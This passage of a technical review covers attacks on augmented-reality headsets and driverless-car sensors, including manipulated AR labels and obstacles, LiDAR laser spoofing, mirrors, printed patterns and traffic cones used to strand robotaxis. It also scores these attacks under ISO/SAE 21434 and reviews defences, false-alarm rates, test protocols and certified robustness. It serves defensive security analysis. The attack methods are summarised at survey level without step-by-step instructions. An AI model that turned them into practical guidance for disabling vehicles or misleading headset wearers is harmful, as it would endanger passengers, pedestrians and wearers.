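In *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) had users wear a Quest 3 and drive a toy car to named buildings in a model city on a 90 by 60 cm board. The app changed the word "hospital" on a building to "hotel" and added false road signs and roadblocks. In a pilot with three people, two did not notice the changed label and drove to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. A pilot this small shows only that the deception can work.

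In *Is It Real?*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about behaviour by testing four attacks on 26 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro. They assumed that the attacker had compromised an app that the wearer trusted to help with a task. Two attacks added virtual objects, either copies of real ones or new ones such as obstacles. The other two changed the appearance of real objects, for example by making a rubbish bin look like a flower pot or adding stains to a product in a shop.

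Each attack changed the behaviour of 85% to 100% of participants, and nobody suspected a deliberate attack. When virtual obstacles blocked the way, 88% of participants walked around them even though they knew the obstacles weren't real. But a detour has little downside in an experiment, so this does not show that people would step into traffic to avoid a virtual object.

### Detecting contradictory content

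Xiu, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether AI models could detect such attacks from the wearer's view. They recorded 312 short videos on a Quest 3 in settings such as navigation, safety inspection and shopping. Half of the videos contained contradictory virtual content. Ten people checked the labels and largely agreed with them.

GPT-5 was the most accurate of 11 models that can interpret images, with 88% of its answers correct, but it took 19 seconds per answer. In that time, someone following a false arrow at 1.35 m/s would walk 26 m. GPT-4o got 85% right in seven seconds when it received three frames per video. The fastest model took four seconds but was right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

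A detector that is highly accurate on a balanced test can still raise many false alarms in everyday use. Suppose one scene in a thousand contains an attack, and the detector is right 88% of the time both on scenes with an attack and on scenes without one. In a thousand scenes, it would raise about 120 false alarms and have an 88% chance of catching the one attack.

The benchmark also covers only virtual items that contradict each other. If an app covers the only hospital sign with a hotel sign, there may be no contradiction. A detector would need the real sign's text, for example from the camera image before any app has drawn over it. In Xiu, Jiang and colleagues' threat model, the detector receives only the combined view.

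*Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares a scene with a stored description of how it should look. In a small demonstration, the method flagged a changed route, a fake control panel and a deleted map. Its suggested alarm threshold is two standard deviations above the normal average. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of harmless frames would trigger the alarm, which is more than one false alarm a minute at one check per second. The method also needs a trustworthy description of the scene in advance, which is more realistic for a factory or control room than for a street.

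### Depth sensors, room models and hand tracking

The published research seems to contain no direct attacks on a headset's depth sensor or its 3D model of the room. Jiang and colleagues describe obstacle recognition, which can combine a camera with a time-of-flight sensor, as a possible target, but did not attack it. Their closest full experiment to an attack on hand tracking targeted the PICO controller, which has its own motion sensors. They also mention a preliminary test in which they changed an avatar's movements by spoofing an infrared camera, but give no results.

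The evidence on tracking cameras is only slightly better. Huang and colleagues report that Chandio and others disturbed camera and motion data together in a 2024 study, but only in recorded datasets.

Attacks on other machines suggest that false light might corrupt the measurements of a headset's time-of-flight sensors, which work like LiDAR, and that anyone who furnishes a room could cause false readings by hanging a mirror. A false surface could also stay in the headset's model of the room after the light or mirror is gone. But the success rates of attacks on cars don't reliably predict how well attacks on headsets would work, because headset sensors work at short range and are designed differently from car LiDARs. The lack of published attacks is also weak evidence that headsets are safe.

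### What the platform can prevent

The operating system's maker can limit what apps read and draw, and can take over the display in an emergency. Permissions control access to data such as camera images and hand positions. Hu and colleagues found when they tried to calibrate headsets that most also restrict access to raw sensor data, and Huang and colleagues note that commercial devices do not let apps overwrite motion-sensor readings. These limits protect privacy and stop a malicious app from feeding false movement into the tracking software. They don't stop attacks that use sound from outside the headset, and they offer little protection against misleading content, because an attacker needs only permission to draw it. Wang and colleagues built all four of their attacks with the Vision Pro's standard programming tools.

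The operating system could also limit what apps may draw, an idea Baldassi and colleagues cite from earlier research. A rule might forbid apps from covering a real warning sign or putting an opaque object in the wearer's path. To enforce it, the system has to recognise the sign correctly, which relies on the same kind of perception that attackers can deceive. Strict rules would also obstruct legitimate apps. For example, a repair guide may need to cover the part it explains.

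Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms record which app produced each object. Labels based on this record would help a wearer who mistakes a virtual product for a real one. They would help less with virtual obstacles, which most participants avoided even when they knew the obstacles weren't real.

Boundaries protect against ordinary inattention, but they fail when the position estimate is wrong or someone changes the settings. In the 2019 "Human Joystick" attack, Casey and colleagues changed unprotected safety settings and steered VR users to places they had chosen. Protecting those settings is a simple remedy. A wrong position estimate is harder to handle, but a headset with a working depth sensor could also measure the distance to the nearest real surface directly, without relying on where the stored boundary seems to be.

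Headset software can switch to passthrough to let VR users see the room again, but only if it detects that something is wrong. Snapback makes this possible because the tracking software has to detect that it has lost position before it resets. A slow drift like the one in the boundary experiment does not trigger that detection.

Wearers also need to be able to trust that passthrough video is live. In SwitchAR, a 2025 study cited by Wang and colleagues, researchers secretly replaced the video with a digital reconstruction of the room, and none of the 20 participants noticed on their own. Only the operating system should therefore be able to turn passthrough on or off, and it should show whether passthrough is on in a way that apps can't imitate.

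Other defences address attacks on the motion sensors. Huang and colleagues suggest filters to block the harmful vibrations, and irregular sampling, which makes the vibrations harder to exploit. Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing motion-sensor readings with the optical flow in the camera images, since sound that shakes the sensor does not move the picture. They also built a headset attachment that vibrates when the sensor reports strong movement, to alert a wearer who is not moving that way. Five volunteers tried it, and their average rating corresponds to noticing the attack within about a minute, but in the boundary experiment a user needs about two seconds to walk too far.

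## Rating which attacks are realistic for each application

The attacks described so far range from a picture on a wall to a laser system that tracks a car from 110 m away, and no developer can give all of them equal attention. The car industry ranks threats with ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 cybersecurity standard. Analysts who follow it rate an attack's difficulty and its potential harm separately, then combine the two ratings into a risk value.

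### How the points work

The standard leaves the method for rating difficulty open, and an annex gives three examples. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which adds up points for five factors. A higher total means a harder attack. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the values.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including finding the weakness and developing the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
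| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses the same boundaries but assigns only 10 points to an attack that takes up to six months. The scores below use Breier and Hou's value of 17 points for that duration, and the difference can change a rating.

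The other two methods in the annex are simpler but work badly for physical attacks. One looks only at the attacker's route and rates every attack that requires physical access as very low. The other uses the exploitability formula of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general system for scoring software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's route, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether a user has to do something. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the product of the other three is at most 0.556, so E can't exceed 0.91, which is within the very low range of up to 1.05. Putting a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet is rated barely feasible by either method, although activists have done it dozens of times.

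Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who found that the attack-potential method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret its "window of opportunity" factor very differently. That factor can add from 0 to 10 points, and the medium band is only six points wide, so disagreement about this factor alone can change an attack's rating.

### From feasibility to risk

Analysts rate impact in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) on a scale from negligible to severe. The rating depends on the consequence, regardless of how sophisticated the attack is. An example matrix in the standard combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), a moderate harm with high feasibility, a major harm with medium feasibility and a severe harm with low feasibility all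 have a risk value of 3.

A nuisance that anyone can cause and a fatal crash that few people could engineer may get the same risk value, even though they call for different defences. It is therefore better to report the feasibility and severity ratings alongside the risk value.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. The countries that apply it include the members of the European Union but not the United States.

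Manufacturers must run a cybersecurity management system that covers each vehicle type from development through production until the last vehicle is off the road. For each type, they must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", put proportionate protections in place and test them before approval. The vehicles must be able to detect and prevent attacks and supply data for investigating them. At least once a year, manufacturers must report what their monitoring found and confirm that the protections still work. Authorities must refuse approval if the risk assessment, protections or tests are inadequate.

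The regulation's list of threats includes interference with sensors. Manufacturers must also consider any relevant risk that is not on the list.

However, the regulation does not prescribe a scoring method. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only as an example of what the authorities' staff should know. The authorities check a sample of the protections themselves and must focus on risks that the manufacturer rated as high, so they are less likely to test an attack that the manufacturer rated as very low.

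Neither document covers headsets. The regulation applies only to vehicles, and ISO/SAE (2021) limit the standard to electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The same method can be used to score attacks on headsets, but it has no legal force there.

### Four cases

These scores are illustrative judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not published ratings. Another analyst could reasonably choose different levels. The LiDAR case appears twice, once for each of two attackers.

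| Case | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone blocks a robotaxi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Printed pattern deceives a camera-only car | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 17 | Medium |
| Roadside laser hides a pedestrian from LiDAR at 60 km/h: first developer | 19 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 38 | Very low |
| The same attack: someone handed working equipment | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 15 | Medium |
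| Malicious app misleads a headset wearer | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |

The cone needs no preparation or skill. Its single point is for having to find a robotaxi that has stopped or is moving slowly.

In the second case, the attacker wants a camera-only car to misjudge the distance to the vehicle ahead. The score assumes a month's work by an expert who has a fairly close substitute for the car's software. The window of opportunity is moderate because the pattern has to stay in view until the car can no longer stop. If the attacker also needs confidential information about the model, the total rises to 21 and the feasibility is low. If the work takes six months instead of one, the total is 30 and the feasibility is very low. With the 2023 paper's value for elapsed time, those six months give a total of 23 and low feasibility.

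A bigger problem is that the points measure the effort a successful attack takes, and it isn't clear that this one would succeed. When researchers tried published sign-hiding attacks on commercial cars, only two of 30 combinations worked. The method has no factor for the chance of failure, so an analyst can only represent it indirectly, as extra time or a narrower window of opportunity.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, also rated the feasibility of a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road as medium, and its overall risk as high. They gave the same ratings to a specially made object placed in the scene. They rated corrupting the training data as highly feasible because injection is easy, whereas Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues thought it would take a break-in or an insider. Pavlitska and colleagues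 justify each feasibility rating with a few words, such as "needs physical proximity", rather than with points, which would show which factor the two groups disagree about.

The headset app attack scores few points because the attacker can use ordinary programming tools, as researchers did on the Vision Pro. Most of the difficulty is in getting the victim to install and trust the app, so the window of opportunity is rated moderate. A strict app review could change that rating to difficult, which would raise the total to 17 and lower the feasibility to medium.

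The next table adds the harm. Like the scores, the impact ratings are judgements, and the risk values follow the standard's example matrix.

| Case | Main harm | Impact | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | The car blocks the road until someone removes the cone | Moderate | High | 3 |
| Printed pattern | Collision with the vehicle ahead | Severe | Medium | 4 |
| LiDAR, first developer | Collision with a pedestrian | Severe | Very low | 2 |
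| LiDAR, handed equipment | Collision with a pedestrian | Severe | Medium | 4 |
| Headset app | The wearer takes a wrong turn or misses a hazard | Moderate | High | 3 |

The LiDAR rows assume a vehicle that relies on one LiDAR, and the total would be higher for a robotaxi with more sensors. The impact of the headset app depends on what the wearer is doing. It could be severe during surgery, which would give a risk of 5.

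### Why the laser attack scores twice

The first developer's 38 points reflect the work of Sato and colleagues, a team of nine from two universities who published two preliminary papers before the full study and had to build the automatic aiming system themselves. The knowledge score is zero because the attack on the sensor without fingerprinting required knowing little more than the LiDAR's height. The window is rated moderate because the attack needs a straight, flat road and a clear line of sight.

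Someone who receives the finished system skips nearly all of this. They need perhaps a week of practice and some technical skill, so the total falls by 23 points even though the car, its sensor and the road are the same.

The equipment score in the table is 7 because a bespoke device is hard to obtain, even if this attacker already has one. An analyst could reasonably argue that this attacker no longer has to obtain anything and enter zero, for a total of 8 and high feasibility. If the equipment score stays at 7 but the attacker has only a few seconds at one difficult spot, the window score rises to 10 and the total to 21, which is low feasibility. Analysts could therefore reasonably rate this attack anywhere from low to high for the same attacker.

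Breier and Hou found a similar drop in a different field, for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a car computer's check of its own software. The attack scored 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a later attacker with the published procedure and the same equipment, so its feasibility rating rose from very low to high. They point out that smart card certification separates the effort of discovering an attack from the effort of repeating it, while ISO/SAE 21434 does not.

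They recommend scoring the follower from the start, unless evidence shows that each new target requires the full development effort again. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so attack methods have plenty of time to spread. The recommendation makes sense for a laser system that works on every car with the same LiDAR. It is less clearly right for a printed pattern, because a software update could suddenly make the pattern useless. Until that update arrives, a follower needs only the image file and a printer, so the attack would score about 4 points if the pattern really worked.

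### What people have done to driverless cars

The recorded interference with robotaxis is much simpler than any of these attacks. In 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel protested against driverless cars in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that switched on its hazard lights and stayed put after two people placed a cone on it, and reports dozens of such incidents over a few months. The group also published a video, quoted in Fortune (2023), telling viewers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and gently place the cone on it.

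The method still worked three years later. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who stops Waymo cars by pulling in front of them, boxes them in with cones and throws eggs at them. Police link him to about 30 incidents since Waymo began driverless service there in September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Waymo put the cost at roughly $2,000. The cars' cameras recorded the man and his vehicle, but the district attorney's office saw no damage and therefore no crime. Officials are still looking for a legal way to stop him.

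The five factors measure whether a person could carry out an attack, but not whether the person wants to or fears getting caught. An attack that costs nothing and may not be illegal will therefore happen more often than its one-point score indicates.

Some interference is violent. Tangermann lists fires, slashed tyres and graffiti. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports that Los Angeles police arrested a man in July 2026 after a bystander filmed someone attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood. The same month, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described vandalism that left a passenger helpless and in grave danger inside the car.

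Because of cases like that, "moderate" may be too mild a rating for a blocked robotaxi. When an attacker is outside, the car's cautious response to obstacles keeps the passenger in danger. A stationary car can also endanger people outside it. According to KQED, San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months of 2023 in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue work, without anyone attacking the cars. If someone deliberately stranded one in front of a fire station, the impact could be severe and the risk value 5, the highest in the matrix.

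None of these reports involves an adversarial patch or a spoofed LiDAR signal.

### Cheap disruption or sophisticated attacks

One reading of this record is that manufacturers should worry about cones and vandals and treat optimised attacks as a laboratory problem. People choose the easiest method that works, and the easy ones work very well. Researchers have mostly studied other attacks. Shen and colleagues noted in 2022 that many published attacks are designed to cause a crash or a traffic violation, while only a few are designed to immobilise the car. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, called one spoofing method "highly impractical" on real roads because the attacker has to keep the device aimed at a moving sensor.

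That judgement held only until February 2025, when Sato and colleagues presented their self-aiming system. The attack is still far from easy, but a rating that depends on one technical obstacle can become wrong as soon as someone removes it.

The lack of known cases is also weak evidence about rare, targeted attacks. Stumpf reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. Even if none of those miles involved a spoofing attack, the true rate could still be as high as one attack per 90 million miles (at 95% confidence), or one every five or six months at the current four million miles a week. This calculation assumes that someone would have recognised an attack. If a laser hid a pedestrian, the crash might look like an ordinary perception failure unless the car had saved its raw sensor data. Past mileage is also a poor guide to what attackers who have not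 started yet will do.

Breier and Hou's idea of dominance helps to show where each position is right. One attack dominates another if it can cause at least the same harm and needs no more of any of the five factors. For stranding a robotaxi, the cone dominates the laser, even for an attacker who already has the laser. Protecting the LiDAR would barely reduce the risk of stranding while cones still work. Cones will also be hard to defend against. Operators can respond faster and remove blockages sooner, but a car taught to ignore cones would be dangerous at every roadworks.

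A cone cannot hide a pedestrian, though, so it is no substitute for the laser in causing a collision. The record of vandalism provides almost no evidence about collision risk, which needs its own rating. The first position is right about disruption but goes too far in dismissing other harms.

Attacks on perception may still stay rare, because someone who only wants to hurt a passenger has simpler options, such as throwing a brick. Deceiving the sensors makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants the crash to look like the car's own mistake or wants to repeat it on many cars. Few people have these goals, but those who do may have the money and patience to carry out an attack rated at 38 points.

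### What has been shown so far

Feasibility scores are more credible when shown with the evidence behind them. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) grades threats by how concretely researchers have demonstrated them, from a weakness in an algorithm on an unrelated task up to tests on a vehicle or similar testbed. The table below applies a comparable scale to the attacks in earlier sections and the incidents above.

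"Shown" means that a commercial product behaved wrongly or misled its user. "In part" means that a physical test exists but lacks an important element, such as a commercial vehicle, a realistic speed or a clear cause. "Simulated only" means that the tests used edited recordings or simulators, and "not shown" means that we found no published test. A dash marks combinations that don't apply.

| What the attacker can do | Robotaxi with several kinds of sensor | Vehicle relying on one LiDAR | Camera-only car | Headset |
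|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place ordinary objects | Shown: cones | In part: mirrors stopped a research vehicle at 8 km/h | In part: wrong depths in real scenes, no automated driving | Not shown |
| Place a prepared pattern, picture or shape | In part: two detectors missed a cone on a scale-model road | In part: a detector missed a specially shaped cube | In part: a production car hit a painted wall, cause unclear | In part: pictures deceived a shared map, on phones |
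| Aim signals at one kind of sensor | In part: one LiDAR deceived at 60 km/h, not the whole car | In part: an automated vehicle hit a dummy at up to 5 km/h | In part: projected lane lines steered small research cars | Shown: ultrasound shifted the safety boundary |
| Aim signals at two kinds of sensor together | Simulated only | – | – | Simulated only |
| Touch the vehicle or headset | Shown: cones on bonnets | Not shown | In part: added and scratched lenses | Not shown |
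| Run malicious software on it | In part: altered LiDAR software, installed with the maker's help | In part: the same test | In part: small research cars | Shown: apps changed what wearers did |

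## Choosing defences and testing them

A risk rating shows which attacks to address first, but where to stop them depends on the stage at which the system loses the correct information. Retraining may be enough against a printed pattern, but a defence against laser pulses that replace a LiDAR's echoes has to act inside the sensor or use data from another sensor.

### Seven classes of defence

The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts defences into seven classes. The limits in the table come mainly from the survey, while the costs are judgements based on the studies in earlier sections.

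| Class | What it does | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor hardware and raw signals | Rejects false signals, for example by pulse fingerprinting | New sensors, sometimes with shorter range | Protects one kind of sensor; stronger spoofers may overcome it |
| Fusion for perception | Combines cameras, LiDAR and radar | More sensors, calibration and computing | An attack can bias the combined result |
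| Fusion for localisation | Combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and LiDAR | The same | The same |
| Model improvements | Trains or redesigns the model to resist attacks | Retraining; sometimes lower accuracy without an attack | Adaptive attacks; few guarantees |
| Consistency checks | Compares results with earlier frames, physics or context | False alarms and delay | Attacks that stay consistent |
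| Control software | Detects and limits unsafe plans | More cautious driving | Misses subtle errors |
| Collaboration | Compares data from several vehicles | Radio links and a way to decide whom to trust | Other vehicles may send false data |

Safe fallback, such as slowing down or stopping, fits best in the control-software class, which includes recovery mechanisms.

The feasibility score can show how much a defence would help. An attacker with a working laser system scored 15 points, which is medium feasibility. If attacking a new LiDAR required confidential information about its scan timing, the score would rise from 15 to 22, and the feasibility would drop to low. But if the person who supplied the equipment also supplied the timing, the score would return to 15.

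Retraining a detector requires no new hardware. In *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024) used it to improve the accuracy of three LiDAR detectors under attack by 5–10%. In one case, the score for pedestrians rose from 55.8% to 66.3%. The researchers warn that training on too many attacked examples can reduce accuracy on normal data.

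A detector can be made both more robust and faster. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) raised average precision on corrupted data by a mean of 4 points while cutting processing time by 14% and peak memory use by 38%. However, the corruption imitated extreme weather, which doesn't adapt to a defence as an attacker would.

Some cross-checks use sensors the vehicle already has. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, compare the position calculated from LiDAR with one calculated from motion sensors. Their method detected LiDAR spoofing and reduced the resulting position error. *MirrorGuard* (2026) uses software alone to remove the phantom points that a mirror creates.

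Collaboration lets a car use another vehicle's view of a hidden area, but *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) notes that the shared messages are open to attack. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *GCP* that existing checks examine messages one frame at a time, so subtle changes can get past them. Their method also looks for inconsistencies over time.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

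Suppose a consistency check runs ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of frames. In an hour, it produces

10 × 3,600 × 0.001 = 36 false alarms

or one every 100 seconds. A car that braked hard each time would be a danger to everyone behind it.

Real attacks are far rarer than false alarms. Waymo's mileage suggests at most about one spoofing attack per 90 million miles, assuming someone would have recognised an attack. Driving that far at an average of 20 mph takes 4.5 million hours, so there would be at least 160 million false alarms for each real attack.

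Requiring the alarm to persist for several frames greatly reduces false alarms if the frames are independent. Three false alarms in a row would then occur about 36,000 × 0.001³ = 0.000036 times an hour, or once in 28,000 hours. There would still be about 160 false alarms per real attack, but an operator could investigate each one.

False alarms are rarely independent, though, because a wet road or a glass building stays in view for many frames. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 36 alarms form about 18 runs averaging two frames each, and a quarter of these runs last at least three frames. The car would then get 4.5 persistent false alarms an hour instead of one every 28,000 hours. Developers therefore need to measure persistent alarms on long recordings, because they can't infer them from the rate per frame.

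Waiting for a third consecutive alarm also delays detection by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 m. An attack that pauses every third frame would never cause three alarms in a row. A rule that requires three alarms within five frames would detect it, but would produce about six times as many false alarms if frames are independent.

### When stopping is what the attacker wants

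If the car stops at every alarm, an attacker can strand it by triggering the alarm, without having to create a convincing obstacle. Jin and colleagues did something similar to individual sensors when they used electromagnetic interference to make a LiDAR's fault monitor shut the LiDAR down.

The planner's caution can also be a weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which carefully placed objects made planning software brake or detour unnecessarily. They suggest that false objects beside the road could have the same effect, and that a series of sensor attacks might block a car at a junction indefinitely. They did not test either idea.

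A graded response gives the attacker less. The car can first rely less on the suspect sensor, then slow down, and stop only if the remaining sensors are not good enough to drive with. Suppose those sensors reliably detect obstacles up to 10 m away, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². Its highest safe speed v is given by

0.5 v + v² / 14 = 10

which is 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h. At that speed, the car could leave the attacker's line of sight or reach a safer place to stop. On a motorway, driving at 32 km/h would itself be dangerous, so the right fallback depends on the road.

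Developers should rate attacks on the fallback as they would any other attack. The rating should account for how long the car would stay stopped and whether staff could move it if someone outside were threatening the passenger. Headsets have a similar problem, because switching to passthrough at every alarm would protect someone playing a game but could dangerously interrupt a surgeon.

### A test protocol

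A test of a defence should include at least these steps:

1. State the attacker's budget: access, knowledge, preparation time, equipment, number of attempts and the largest allowed change to the input.
2. Test each scene with and without the attack, and with and without the defence.
3. Let the attacker study the defence and redesign the attack.
4. Test the complete system, including sensor fusion, in closed loop.
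5. Vary the distance, speed, weather and sensor model.
6. Report collisions, needless stops and reaction times, with the number of runs behind each figure.

A test result is hard to interpret without a stated limit on the attack's strength. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) notes that when an attack fools a detector, either the detector is weak or the attack is unusually strong. It therefore tested six LiDAR detectors with perturbations that increase in fixed levels. Testing this way also shows how much stronger an attacker must become before a defence fails.

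The runs without an attack show how much the defence degrades performance in everyday use, and how often the system fails even when it isn't attacked. Good results in normal conditions don't predict good results under attack. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that recent detectors were much more accurate than older ones on normal data but still fragile under attack, even for objects close to the car.

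Testing against an adaptive attacker matters because defences often rely on a pattern in existing attacks. Early attacks on point clouds tended to move points away from an object's surface, so deleting isolated points worked well. *PWAVEP* (2026) notes that this defence became less effective as attacks improved. The attacker in the test should have the same budget after learning about the defence as before, since a few hours of adaptation are a poor substitute for months of design.

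The complete system can be safer or more fragile than its parts. Researchers have successfully attacked the neural network Apollo uses to predict other vehicles' movements. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, Apollo uses this network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, so a simplified research system that always used it would exaggerate the threat. But when they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a fusion detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead, although neither sensor's data were false. Testing each sensor separately would not have revealed this failure.

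The number of tests grows quickly. Each approach covers a range of distances, but four speeds, three kinds of weather and three sensor models still make 36 combinations. Running each combination ten times, with and without the attack and with and without the defence, takes 1,440 runs.

### What ten runs can show

If an attack succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

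p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The same formula gives the highest failure rate of a defence that worked in every run.

| Runs, all with the same result | Highest compatible rate of the opposite result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An attack that failed in all ten trials could therefore still work about a quarter of the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. Five attempts would give a 78% chance of at least one success at a rate of 26%, and a 39% chance at a rate of 9.5%.

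This affects how to read Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests on commercial cars. They ran each combination three times, so three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations, and this overall pattern is much stronger evidence than the result for any single combination.

Small tests can make an ineffective defence look effective. Suppose an attack succeeds in eight of ten runs without a defence and in four of ten with it. The defence seems to halve the success rate, but a drop at least this large would happen about one time in twelve even if the defence had no effect. The attack also has to work well without the defence, because an attack that normally succeeds only 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing in all ten defended runs by luck.

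Extra frames cannot replace repeated runs, because frames from the same run are not independent. A drive that produces 500 frames covers only one approach with one patch in one kind of light.

Small physical tests are still useful. One successful attack shows that the attack is possible, and ten runs can reveal a defence that fails half the time. Showing that a defence fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure, which few teams can do on a test track. A sensible compromise is to run thousands of simulations, then repeat the worst cases on the track and check that the simulator predicted them correctly.

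### What a certificate guarantees

In certified robustness, a typical certificate for an input x and a model F proves that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where r is the certified radius. No attack that stays within this radius can change the output, however clever it is.

One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most frequent answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

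r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 90% and p₂ = 10%, r is 0.64. On a greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1. This certificate therefore wouldn't cover even one such pixel, let alone a patch.

Smoothing is also slow. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image and leaves a chance, typically below 0.1%, of certifying an input wrongly. *LipSSD* (2026) describes an object detector that needs 2,000 runs for each smoothed detection, or 20,000 runs a second at ten frames a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices, but only for image classification.

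Other certificates deal with patches directly. *CertMask* (2025) covers parts of the image with a set of masks chosen so that they cover a patch wherever it is. The defender must know the patch's size, and the method doesn't yet handle video. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) extends patch certificates to images with several labels. Such a certificate can guarantee that the model still reports a pedestrian in the image, but it doesn't guarantee the pedestrian's reported location.

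Certificates for 3D data cover small changes to simple inputs. In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) divide a point cloud into 32 overlapping groups, classify each group and take a majority vote. On computer models of single objects, they could certify some results up to a total change of about 0.12 in L2 norm, compared with 0.02 for randomised smoothing. If all 1,024 points moved equally, each could move by only about 0.004. The certificate assumes that the number of points stays the same, so it doesn't cover a laser that adds or removes them. Earlier methods can certify against a limited number of added or deleted points, but not against points that move.

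It is hard to certify models against even slight camera movements. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) tried to certify models that recognise traffic signs against rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to 1 m. They succeeded for none of the 100 images, although 178 of the 600 checks ran out of time, so part of this result reflects the limits of the method. For a model that decides whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of images against 10 cm shifts and 1% against one-degree rotations, and a car's camera can easily pitch by that much when the car brakes.

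The most encouraging result is for a simpler problem, estimating a camera's position from an image of an object with a known shape, such as a road sign. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) calculates a certified range of possible positions, which contained the true position in all 100 simulated images and all 138 real ones. Each calculation took two to three seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 m. The guarantee also assumes that the image contains one clearly visible, unaltered object, and an attacker could break that assumption.

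*COMMIT* (2024) comes closer to what a car needs by aiming to guarantee that a camera-LiDAR system detects the vehicle ahead, with a box that overlaps the true one by at least a set amount. But the guarantee covers only chosen types of change within fixed limits, and certifying one detection doesn't establish that the car will brake in time.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) identify a more basic gap, which is that a certificate shows how far an input would have to change to alter the model's answer, but not whether that answer is correct. If a patch has already hidden a pedestrian, the model's wrong answer may still receive a certificate. A model that gives the same answer to every image would pass every certification test. Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers who can see certificates may use them to search for weaknesses more efficiently.

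Certificates are therefore most useful for supporting a specific claim about one component, such as its resistance to faint pixel changes. The test report should state the type and size of change the certificates cover, and physical tests still have to cover everything else.

### Disclosure and road tests

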